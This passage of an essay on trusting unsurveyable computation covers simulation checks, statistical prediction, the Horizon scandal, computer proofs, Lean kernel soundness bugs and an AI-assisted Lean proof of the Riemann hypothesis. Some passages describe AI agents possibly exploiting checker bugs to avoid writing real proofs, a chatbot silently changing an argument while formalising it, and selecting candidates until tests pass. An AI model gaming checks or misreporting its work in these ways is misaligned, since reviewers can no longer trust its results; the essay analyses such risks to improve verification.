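The more serious difficulty is that scientists often cannot test the model and the computing method separately. The philosopher Eric Winsberg points out that they usually compare the combined output with whatever facts they have. A match may occur because an error in the model has cancelled an error in the calculation. Frigg and Reiss concede that this problem is new for modelling, though it is a version of an old one in the philosophy of science. The problem makes it riskier to extend a successful simulation to new conditions, because the errors may no longer cancel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, revised in 2026, challenges their view more strongly. Modellers sometimes choose equations because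 they offset errors from the computing method, which makes it hard even to say what checking the two separately would mean.

Even so, people who understand a method can test it without following each step of a calculation. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and always grows at a rate equal to its own size. A computer can estimate its value after one unit of time by moving forward in small steps, each time adding the current size multiplied by the length of the step. Ten steps give 2.594, twenty give 2.653 and forty give 2.685. In theory, halving the step should roughly halve the error, so the gaps between successive answers should roughly halve too, and they do, from 0.060 to 0.032. If this continues, the remaining gaps will add up to about another 0.032, which gives an estimate of 2.717, close to the exact answer, which rounds to 2.718.

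Scientists run the same kind of test on simulations with billions of steps, by making the grid finer and checking whether and how fast the results settle down. They don't need to know the right answer in advance, but they do need to know how the errors should shrink, and that is the main benefit of understanding the method. If the differences between successive results grew instead, they would suspect a bug or too coarse a grid. The test can't show whether the equation was the right one, and it works only because the computer is solving an equation. A trained neural network usually has no such equation behind its answers.

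Even if nobody can inspect a simulation as de Prony's checkers inspected a sheet, Frigg and Reiss's two questions remain useful, since someone who finds that a simulation has failed needs to know whether to change the equations or the code. The philosophers John Symons and Ramón Alvarado add a caution, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports. Being sure of mathematics is not a reason to trust a particular machine that does mathematics, just as nobody trusts a person's arithmetic merely because the rules of arithmetic are sound. The machine needs a record of its own. (Computer-assisted proofs raise a similar worry.)

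### Formulas against experts

De Prony's formulas came from mathematics, and most simulations in physics start from an established theory. But psychologists have found that formulas with almost no theory behind them often predict people's behaviour better than experts can.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist who also treated patients, collected the early evidence in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Each study compared how accurately experts and a formula predicted outcomes, such as which prisoners would break parole or which patients would recover. Meehl counted between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly he judged their relevance. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

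Theodore Sarbin ran one of these studies in 1943, on the grades of 162 new students at the University of Minnesota. A clerk predicted the grades by putting each student's school rank and score on one aptitude test into an equation. Counsellors made their predictions from those two numbers, further test results and an interview. For men, the correlation between predicted and actual grades (where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) was 0.35 for the counsellors and 0.45 for the equation. For women, it was 0.69 and 0.70. Despite their extra information, the counsellors did no better than the equation for women and worse for men.

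A formula like Sarbin's gives each piece of information the weight that best fits past cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes showed that fitting the weights is often unnecessary. One can put the pieces of information on a common scale and add them up. In one of his comparisons, 80 graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the grades of 90 other students from ten pieces of information. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Equal weights reached 0.60, slightly better than the 0.57 that fitted weights reached on fresh cases, because weights fitted to only 90 students partly reflect accidents of the sample.

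The calculation is easy to do on paper. Suppose a college has three applicants and knows each one's school grades, test score and teacher's rating out of ten. Among past applicants, grades averaged 3.0 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.4, test scores 500 with a standard deviation of 100, and ratings 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Subtracting the average from each applicant's figure and dividing by the standard deviation puts all three measures on a common scale.

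| Applicant | Grades | Test | Rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.6 → +1.5 | 450 → −0.5 | 7.5 → +1.0 | +2.0 |
| B | 3.0 → 0 | 650 → +1.5 | 6 → 0 | +1.5 |
| C | 2.8 → −0.5 | 600 → +1.0 | 4.5 → −1.0 | −0.5 |

The formula predicts that A will do best and C worst. Counting the test double would put B ahead of A, so weights can decide a close case. Weights matter less over a large group, because applicants who are strong on one measure tend to be strong on the others. If two measures correlate at 0.5, a score that counts the first one double correlates at 0.98 with one that counts them equally.

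Experts are also inconsistent. Dawes reports that when researchers built a formula to imitate the Illinois judges' predictions, without using the real grades, its predictions had a correlation of 0.50 with those grades, well above the judges' result. The formula used roughly the judges' priorities but applied them the same way every time. Experts are still needed to decide which information is worth collecting and whether more of it is a good or a bad sign. Dawes thought people were much better at this than at combining the information.

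*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald, Lebow and colleagues, is the largest comparison from this period and combined 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Formulas and other fixed procedures were clearly more accurate in 63 studies, experts were in 8, and 65 were roughly tied. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate. The gap was no smaller for more experienced experts, and it was wider when the information included a clinical interview. Nearly half the studies were ties, so the results do not show that experts are usually bad at prediction. But the cost of an expert is hard to justify when a clerk can use a formula to make an equally accurate prediction in a minute.

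These formulas fit poorly with Duede's view of why people could rely on older aids. No physical process ties a formula to the student grades it predicts, and no theory implies that a test and a teacher's rating deserve equal weight in it. People rely on the formula mainly because it has worked, which is also the main reason for relying on many AI systems. One difference is that anyone can read the whole formula and see what it leaves out.

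### The broken leg

Meehl himself raised the best-known objection. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday night, but somebody then learns that he has just broken his leg. It would be silly to stick to the formula. Broken legs are too rare for anyone to have included them in it, but an expert who knows the person can notice them, along with countless other rare events that could matter as much.

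The reply is that experts see too many "broken legs", or exceptions to the formula. When a prediction is yes or no, overriding the formula helps only when the formula is wrong. If it is right in 80 of 100 cases and a doctor reverses ten of its predictions at random, she will on average spoil eight right answers and fix two wrong ones, leaving 74 right. She improves on the formula only if it was wrong in more than half the cases she reverses.

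In practice experts often fail to recognise when they should override a formula. Dawes, Faust and Meehl's *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) describes a study in which clinicians tried to detect progressive brain dysfunction from test results. A formula got 83 per cent of new cases right, while experienced clinicians with the same data got 58 per cent. Seeing the formula's conclusions raised the clinicians' score to 75 per cent, but they would have done better to copy them. A broken leg is an unusually good reason to reject a formula's prediction that someone will go to the cinema, because it is easy to verify and its effect is well understood. A doctor's feeling that a patient is different seldom meets that standard. Still, this argument for following the formula assumes that its record comes from cases like the present one, and that someone can spot a real exception when there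 is one.

### Horizon

British subpostmasters, who run local post offices, were responsible under their contracts for missing money. From the late 1990s they kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system developed by Fujitsu. If a branch held less cash than Horizon recorded, the Post Office demanded the difference from the subpostmaster and in many cases prosecuted them.

Sometimes the missing money had never existed. In 2015 a subpostmaster at Dalmellington in Scotland tried to record a transfer of £8,000 to another branch. The screen seemed to freeze, so she pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which left her accounts £24,000 out.

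Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed English prosecutors to use a computer record only if they could show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office objected that prosecutions might fail on technical grounds. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it was not, as they had long done with devices such as speedometers and traffic lights. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums this up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that Parliament had dropped the equivalent safeguard for civil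 cases in 1995, but that no such presumption replaced it.

The prosecution still had to prove theft or false accounting, but it no longer had to prove that Horizon worked. A defendant who wanted to challenge the accounts needed evidence of a fault, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records of known faults. A subpostmaster who did not know what had gone wrong had difficulty asking for the right documents.

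The comparison with a speedometer was also poor. A faulty speedometer tends to be wrong on every journey, so a few test drives will reveal the fault, but software can be right millions of times and fail only after a particular series of events. Symons and Jack Horner, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, point out that a typical large program has more than a hundred million possible paths, too many to test, and that testing a sample of them is a poor guide to errors in the rest.

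Even if Horizon had a good overall record, a shortfall in its accounts would have been weak evidence of guilt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in one year software faults create false shortfalls in 50 of 10,000 branches, and subpostmasters steal from 20 other branches. Horizon's accounts would be free of such faults in 99.5 per cent of branches, but 50 of the 70 branches with a shortfall would have an innocent subpostmaster. Prosecutors looked only at branches with shortfalls, where errors were bound to be much more common than in the system as a whole.

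Mayer Brown reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015, compared with about 90 in the previous 11 years. Some went to prison. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act quashing hundreds of convictions. The presumption was only part of the cause. The Post Office also failed to disclose faults it knew about and kept insisting that the system was reliable, but the presumption made those failures harder for defendants to expose.

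In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. In a press release, *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, it accepted that Horizon had shown the presumption to be flawed. The presumption was still in force in March 2026, when the House of Lords debated the Victims and Courts Bill. In Parallel Parliament's partial record, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), Lord Beamish complains that the government has put reform in the "too hard to deal with" category. Baroness Kidron asks how defendants can make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence. She acknowledges ministers' concern that computers are now everywhere, but thinks that AI's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods makes the presumption even less defensible.

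The ministers' concern is reasonable, because if prosecutors had to prove that every phone and till was working, many sound cases would become slow or impossible. But before presuming that a system worked, courts could require whoever relies on it to disclose its known faults. Another minister, Lord Stockwood, has said work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

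Campaigners have also turned their attention to Capture, an accounting program that some branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the program was faulty and that the first conviction based on it was going to the Court of Appeal. The convicted subpostmaster had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the outcome. In June 2026 the Post Office was still opposing the appeal (Flinders, 2026, *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*).

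## Can a proof that nobody has read be believed?

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries with a common border have different colours. Mathematicians had been looking for a proof of this result, known as the four-colour theorem, since the 1850s. Their proof includes a calculation that took more than a thousand hours on the computers of the time, and nobody has ever done it by hand.

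### What the computer did

Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. If some maps need five colours, there must be a smallest such map, with the fewest countries. Suppose it contains a country with only three neighbours. If we shrink that country to a point, the remaining map has fewer countries, so four colours are enough for it. The three neighbours use at most three of those colours, which leaves one for the missing country when we put it back. The original map therefore didn't need five colours. Mathematicians call an arrangement of countries *reducible* if an argument like this shows that the smallest five-colour map can't contain it.

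Every map contains a country with five neighbours or fewer, and the case of five is much harder than the others. Alfred Kempe thought he had dealt with it in 1879, and other mathematicians accepted his proof until Percy Heawood found the mistake eleven years later. Appel and Haken replaced the single country with a list of almost 2,000 larger arrangements. They argued, mostly by hand, that the smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of them. The computer then showed that every arrangement on the list was reducible. The largest have a ring of fourteen countries around them, which can be coloured in about 200,000 ways.

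### Did it turn mathematics into an experiment?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem changed what kind of knowledge mathematics is. A proof normally convinces mathematicians, he said, because they can survey it, going through the steps and seeing that each one follows. *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* (Enayat, 2026) connects this requirement with Wittgenstein, who held that people must be able to recognise and reproduce a proof, however long it is. Mathematicians could rerun the computer's cases, but nobody could realistically read through them. They had to believe that the machine had worked and that the program did what it was meant to do, and the evidence for both was empirical. Tymoczko concluded that people know the theorem partly by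 experiment.

Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, whose early proofs all turn out to be right. Later Simon announces results with proofs too long for anyone else to follow, and other Martians begin to write "Simon says" as a step in their own arguments. Tymoczko thought "by computer" was the same kind of step, although people have better grounds for accepting it because they know how computers work.

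Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people find out that they have a proof, not part of what makes it a proof. On this view the computer changed only the method of checking. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker pointed out in the same year that ordinary proofs also contain calculations. Someone who multiplies two long numbers on paper relies on having copied the digits correctly. If such a calculation counts as an experiment, mathematics was experimental long before computers.

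Tyler Burge's reply, in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998), separates what makes a belief possible from what justifies it. A student needs her eyes to read a printed proof and her memory to follow it to the end, but her justification for believing the theorem does not rest on seeing the ink or on the premise that her memory is reliable. Burge holds that people are entitled to accept what a rational source presents as true, without prior evidence of its reliability, unless they have reason to doubt it. He extends this to computers, whose powers come from rational people. Someone could then learn the four-colour theorem from a computer's output and still know it *a priori*, with a justification that does not depend on experience.

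Burge may be right that people are entitled to start by trusting a computer proof, but they lose that entitlement once they have a reason for doubt, and long programs often contain mistakes. The evidence that removes the doubt, such as a second program that gives the same answer, is the empirical kind Tymoczko had in mind. Mathematicians looked for such evidence. In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler computer proof with 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a computer checked the whole argument, including the part Appel and Haken had done by hand.

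### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler suggested that no way of packing equal balls is denser than a greengrocer's stack of oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, having done part of the work with Samuel Ferguson. The proof had about 300 pages of text and three gigabytes of programs and data.

The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees. After about four years, they reported that they were 99 per cent certain of the proof but could not certify all the calculations and had no energy left to continue. The journal published the main paper in 2005. By then Hales had begun a project called Flyspeck to check every logical step of the proof by computer. A large team completed the check in 2014. During the project, Hales and colleagues published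 a list of corrections to the original proof.

Few referees attempt as much as Hales's did. Klowden and Tao write in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (2026) that papers in some fields now routinely exceed a hundred pages, and that referees don't always check them line by line. Experienced readers rely partly on "smell", an early impression of whether the author understands the difficulties and has a plan for them. This works reasonably well for human authors, because a paper with bad mistakes usually has other noticeable flaws. But an AI model learns to produce text that looks like a correct proof, so its writing can be polished even when the argument is nonsense.

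### How a proof assistant works

Around a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of statements, each of which either is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. For example, if "A" and "A implies B" are already on the list, "B" can go on it too. Checking such a list takes no insight, only comparing symbols in the way Leibniz called blind thinking. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who has tried to publish proofs strictly in this form. Such proofs would be far too long. Programs called proof assistants make the form practical.

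The most popular proof assistant is Lean. Suppose a user wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. She first defines n as even if there is a whole number k with n = k + k. She then writes the statement to be proved, that for all a and b, if a and b are even then so is a + b. For the proof, she writes a = j + j and b = k + k for some j and k, and shows that a + b = (j + k) + (j + k), so j + k is the whole number the definition requires. In practice she can leave most of the details to automatic search, which fills in every step and passes the result to Lean's kernel. The kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows the rules and the last one is exactly the statement she wrote.

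The kernel is small compared with everything around it. A programmer quoted in the Zulip Chat Archive (2024), a record of Lean users' discussions, puts it at a couple of thousand lines of code, which is short enough for experts to read and argue about.

Checking an answer can be far easier than finding it. Working out by hand which two numbers multiply to give 8,051 takes some effort, but anyone given 83 and 97 can confirm the answer in a minute, no matter who supplied it. The same is true of a formal proof. If a proof checker's kernel accepts only valid proofs, then any proof it accepts is valid, whether it came from a professor or a neural network that nobody understands. The search for a proof can therefore be completely opaque, because the check doesn't rely on the source being reliable.

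The reliability of a proof checker matters more when an AI system can submit many attempts. Suppose a system makes 1,000 attempts to prove a theorem and only one is valid. A checker that wrongly passes one bad proof in a thousand will accept about two proofs, the valid one and a bad one. The same error rate would matter little for a careful mathematician who submits a single proof.

### The bugs of 2026

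The Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof, made with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, even though it was worthless.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). When the kernel unpacked one complicated kind of definition, it dropped some of the parts before checking them. A malformed expression in those parts could lead the kernel to accept a contradiction, from which anything can be proved. Lean's developers fixed the bug within an hour of receiving a minimal example.

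Lean users could also check proofs with nanoda, a separately written checker, but a week-old version of nanoda accepted the disproof too. It checked the place that the kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug stopped it from detecting the error there. De Moura concludes that an independent checker still helps, because it took two different bugs for both checkers to accept the disproof.

That is the reasoning behind Hacking's two microscopes, but it is weaker here. A blood platelet isn't designed to look the same under both instruments, whereas a person or an AI system can search for the rare false proof that both checkers accept. Multiplying the checkers' chances of failure gives the wrong answer when somebody chooses the proof in this way. This proof put the error that the kernel missed in a form that the old version of nanoda also missed.

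Lawrence Paulson, who works on a rival proof assistant called Isabelle, writes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he had never heard of an independent checker catching such an error after the kernel had missed it. Two days later de Moura reported several more mistakes in the kernel, found with the help of an OpenAI cybersecurity system, and nanoda caught all of them. This partly answers Paulson, though the mistakes came to light in a bug hunt and not in proofs that someone had offered in earnest. His main complaint, that Lean's kernel has complicated kinds of definition built into it, still stands. Systems such as HOL Light, which Hales's team used, construct them outside the kernel from a few axioms, so a mistake there can't produce a contradiction.

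Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, decided that the proof checker needed its own proof. In *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he recalls people worrying that AI agents might exploit a bug to avoid writing a real proof. He has not seen an agent do this without being asked, but AI had become very good at finding bugs. His checker, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that whatever it accepts is consistent, provided that set theory is consistent. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote both the checker and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), con-leche can check all of Mathlib, Lean's 2.5-million-line library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

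The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug. To guard against this, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, with a proof that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. The reasoning is also circular, since Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. But a bug in the kernel would matter here only if that proof happened to depend on it.

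The assumption about set theory can't be removed, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) states that Lean's logic is consistent exactly if the standard axioms of set theory remain consistent after one adds infinitely many "inaccessible" sets, which are infinite sets too large for the standard axioms to prove that they exist. Most mathematicians are far more confident of this assumption than of any 300-page paper.

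### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis and published the result on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which for numbers s greater than 1 is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + ..., and which mathematicians extend to every complex number except 1. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Bernhard Riemann suggested in 1859 that every other zero has real part ½. The positions of the zeros determine how closely the prime numbers keep to their average spacing, and many theorems in number theory begin "if the Riemann hypothesis is true".

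Alpöge published a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean. *AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) estimates that sounding out the code in one's head at an ordinary pace, without stopping to think, would take more than 13 working years. The note mentioned a written version of over 250,000 pages, but *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called this figure a joke and said the real length was about 60,000. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) says that he guided the AI's work for months. Still, neither he nor anyone else had read the result.

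The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it. They had applied four tests from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post from the previous week.

The first question is whether the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge used the version already in Mathlib, which experts in Lean and number theory had examined long before there was a proof.

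The second is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. This depends partly on equipment. The Xena post describes running out of memory on Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem earlier in the year and having to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores. For the Riemann proof, dozens of people reported that the code compiled, and all of them obtained the same exported file.

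The third is whether the code proves that statement and not another. This can be harder to tell than it sounds, because Lean is flexible enough that a large library can change what familiar symbols mean. *Validating a Lean Proof*, the official guide in The Lean Language Reference, puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as deliberately deceptive ones. It recommends writing the statement in a separate file that the proof can't alter, then using a program to compare it with the statement that was proved. The communities did this with two independent tools.

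The last test is whether the proof is valid. The communities ran the exported file through the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several checkers by other programmers. The file contains only data, so it can't interfere with the computer that reads it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records the first evening's checks. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran them with an AI coding agent and posted the logs so that others could repeat the checks. All 175,187 files had compiled. The main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, which rules out the common trick of writing "sorry" in place of a missing proof, because Lean lists each use of "sorry" as an extra axiom. Nanoda had accepted the full proof in 28 minutes and con-leche in a little over three. The official kernel was still checking the exported file, although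 it had already passed the compiled files one at a time. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean had returned no verdict, because the proof used a kind of definition they did not support.

The proof is opaque in only one of the two ways that Durán and Formanek distinguish. The record is complete and public, so nothing is hidden, but nobody can survey it. That may be temporary. Five days after the release, another Anthropic employee, Luke Sernau, published a version whose compact edition has about 76,000 lines. At Cutts's pace, a person could read that edition in about sixteen working days if its lines are not longer, though understanding it would take much more time.

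### The lines that somebody has to read

Only the first of the four tests needs a human reader. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* sets out the part of the shorter edition, about twenty lines, that a person must read to know what that edition proves. These lines cover the Riemann hypothesis and some related claims about similar functions. The hypothesis itself takes one line: every complex number at which zeta is zero, except the negative even numbers and the number 1, has real part ½.

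David Loeffler's first formal statement of the hypothesis lacked the last exception, for the point 1. Zeta has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. If that value had happened to be 0, the point would have counted as a "zero" with real part 1, and Loeffler's statement would have been false. Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out this danger. Because the value is not 0, the exception changes nothing, but it took people who knew the subject to see that it might.

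Mistakes like this are easy to make. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a two-line statement that looks like the theorem but covers all natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. The statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a statement, although nobody could prove it.

An error that makes a statement too strong tends to come to light because nobody manages to prove the statement. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. The Xena post says its writer had met nobody who claimed to have checked them carefully, and it treats Axiom's success in proving the theorem as the best evidence that they are right.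 If the library defined one of the listed groups wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the claim that the list is complete would be false.

Errors that make a statement too weak are more dangerous, since they make the proof easier. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) made such an error on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean gives 0 whenever the true answer would be negative, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis used this subtraction to measure how far two primes were from adding up to the target, so 3 and 3 counted as a solution for every even number from 6 up, including 20. All six kernel checks correctly accepted the proof, because the statement it proved was true, but that statement was weaker than Goldbach's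 conjecture.

A sceptic therefore has to consider slightly more than the twenty lines. If Mathlib's definition of zeta gave a function with no zeros, the formal hypothesis would be trivially true. We can rule this out because people have examined the definition and Mathlib contains other theorems about it, including one that proves the trivial zeros exist. This confidence comes from comparing the formal object with what people already know about the real one, much as people trust a thermometer that gives the expected reading in melting ice.

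### Does a proof have to be understood?

Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede think that mathematicians should not be satisfied with this. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, they argue that proofs have always been intelligible and shareable, and that this is how a proof justifies belief. A reader who follows a proof has her own reasons to believe it, and in principle she can check it "without having to trust anyone else". Scientists usually can't do that with a colleague's measurements. De Toffoli and Duede accept that formal proofs are better at guaranteeing that a conclusion follows, but they think the flood of AI-generated ones should make mathematicians ask what they want from a proof.

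Ellenberg, one of the mathematicians who spotted the problem at 1, took a similar position a year before the release. Cutts reports that Ellenberg said in an interview that he would not regard a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a proof, and would not care that it existed.

Whether people now have good reason to believe the hypothesis is a separate question from whether they have gained what a proof usually gives them. The argument from intelligibility does not show that they lack good reason to believe it. People also don't have to rely on testimony, since anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can run the checkers on the Lean proof. They do have to rely on a computer, but the attention of people reading an ordinary proof can fail too, and Kempe's readers accepted a false proof for eleven years.

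Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post that draws on a report in *Scientific American*, describes another proof of the hypothesis, a 940-page one that Alessandro Masullo of Stanford wrote without AI. When Alpöge's proof appeared, the number theorist Brian Conrad had been reviewing Masullo's for months, and it still needed major revision before experts could judge whether its method worked. Masullo's proof may well be right, and mathematicians could learn much more from it. But in November 2026, Alpöge's proof was much better evidence that the hypothesis was true, even though nobody could read it.

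The same post mentions critics who found empty definitions in the middle of Alpöge's code. These would be a bad sign in a manuscript, but they don't undermine a proof checked by the kernel, as long as the final statement uses only Mathlib's definitions and every step towards it is valid.

On the second question De Toffoli and Duede have a much stronger case. Enayat cites the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who argued in 1999 that proofs carry methods and connections that the theorem alone does not. A kernel's acceptance conveys none of these, and the Lean and Mathlib communities themselves look forward to others explaining the new ideas in Alpöge's proof. (Terence Tao has a related worry, that proofs will arrive faster than people can digest them.)

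Publishing a readable version next to the code is only a partial remedy, because the two may not match. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but the argument a person would read was still wrong. Bastounis and colleagues found subtler mismatches in OpenAI's announced proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. For example, one bound in the written proof uses four extra derivatives, where the Lean version needs five. They say the Lean check does not show that the written proof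 is right, but they do not claim that it is wrong.

How much an unread proof lacks depends on what someone wants to use it for. A mathematician who needs the Riemann hypothesis as a premise can now use it, much as an engineer uses an entry in a table of logarithms, and Lean will check that she applies it correctly. A mathematician who hoped the proof would show why the zeros lie on a line, or how to attack the next problem, has gained very little so far, so "empty triumph" describes only the second case.

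### Where there is no kernel

People who accept Alpöge's proof are not relying on Claude's reasoning. If Claude had reached the proof through lucky guesses, their grounds for belief would be the same. The case therefore gives little support for relying on an AI system's unchecked conclusions, however hard the problems it has solved.

The difference is visible even within mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers of AI-generated results, fewer than half of them with any Lean code. By mid-November it had retracted three papers because of a sign error, none of which had any code. Including code was not enough either, since Xena counted about 38 papers out of 290 in which the code did not state the main theorem. Readers of those papers are in the same position as Hales's referees, but with many more pages to read.

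A kernel needs an exact statement and a chain of steps whose validity depends on nothing outside it. A doctor who asks an AI system whether a patient should have an operation can supply neither. Nobody can define in twenty lines what would be best for the patient, and the answer depends on facts about the patient's body that logic alone cannot establish. The AI system may give its reasons, and they may be good, but no program accepts every good medical reason and rejects every bad one. The doctor can find out later how the patient fared, but she will learn little from that about what would have happened with the other choice. To judge the advice beforehand, she needs to know how reliable its source is, which does not matter when a kernel checks a proof.

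In many fields, the available checks are useful but cover only part of what people want to know. Programmers can test software, and biologists can compare a predicted protein structure with an experiment, but these checks are far easier to satisfy by accident than Lean's kernel. When an AI system produces a thousand candidate programs and keeps the one that passes the tests, that program may be correct, or it may have faults the tests miss. The more candidates the system tries, the weaker the evidence a pass provides, unless someone also improves the tests.

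## How does a team know what none of its members can check?

In 1983, 99 physicists published a short paper on how often high-energy light hitting hydrogen produces charmed particles, a short-lived kind of matter. The philosopher John Hardwig asked one of them, William Bugg, how they had done it. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. The physicists then split into five regional groups, looked through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 events and found 47 in which charmed particles had appeared. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) says that many contributors to such a paper do not even know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it.

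Nobody could have done this work alone. Even if one physicist had lived long enough to do it all, the result would have been obsolete by the end, because Bugg expected another group to find a considerably better method within three years.

### Hardwig's argument

Philosophers have often assumed that anyone who knows something has the evidence for it. Hardwig thought teamwork made this hard to maintain. In an imaginary, much smaller version of the experiment, Ann has tested the cameras and knows how sharply they focus. Carl takes her word for it and works out that the photographs will show charmed particles. Beth has measured how much light entered the chamber. Dana takes Beth's and Carl's word and calculates how often the light produces charmed particles. Evan reads the result and believes Dana.

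Suppose all five are right. Dana has never tested the cameras, and Ann can't do Dana's calculation. If knowing the result requires having all the evidence for it, none of the five knows it. Accepting this would mean that a great deal of modern science is not knowledge, which Hardwig found very unattractive. He saw two alternatives. One is that Dana and Evan may know the result through other people, without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding it. The other is that the team knows the result together, although no member knows it individually.

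On either view, the chain has to end with people who have the evidence themselves. If Ann never tested the cameras, the others' confidence in her doesn't make up for it.

Hardwig left the choice to his readers in 1985, but in *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991) he defended knowing through others. He relied on the principle that if Dana has good reason to believe that Beth has good reason to believe something, then Dana has good reason to believe it too. In *Believing on Trust* (2014), Kappel points out that the principle is almost trivial when "has good reason to believe" is replaced with "knows". People can only know what is true, so if Dana knows that Beth knows how much light there was, Dana can work out that Beth's figure is right. It is harder to explain how Dana knows that Beth knows. Members of a large team can seldom establish that every colleague knows what they report.

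According to Kappel, a scientist can gain knowledge by trusting colleagues if her habit of trusting is reliable, meaning that she is selective about whom she believes and stops believing someone when there are signs that something is wrong. This resembles Durán and Formanek's view of computer simulations.

### Does the team know, or do its members?

Some philosophers think Hardwig underestimated how much evidence individuals have. They reply, according to Miller and Freiman's survey of the debate, *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour*, that Dana has no direct evidence about the cameras but may have plenty of indirect evidence, such as Ann's past successes and other people's reports that agree with Ann's. This could be enough for Dana to know the result without anyone else holding her evidence for her.

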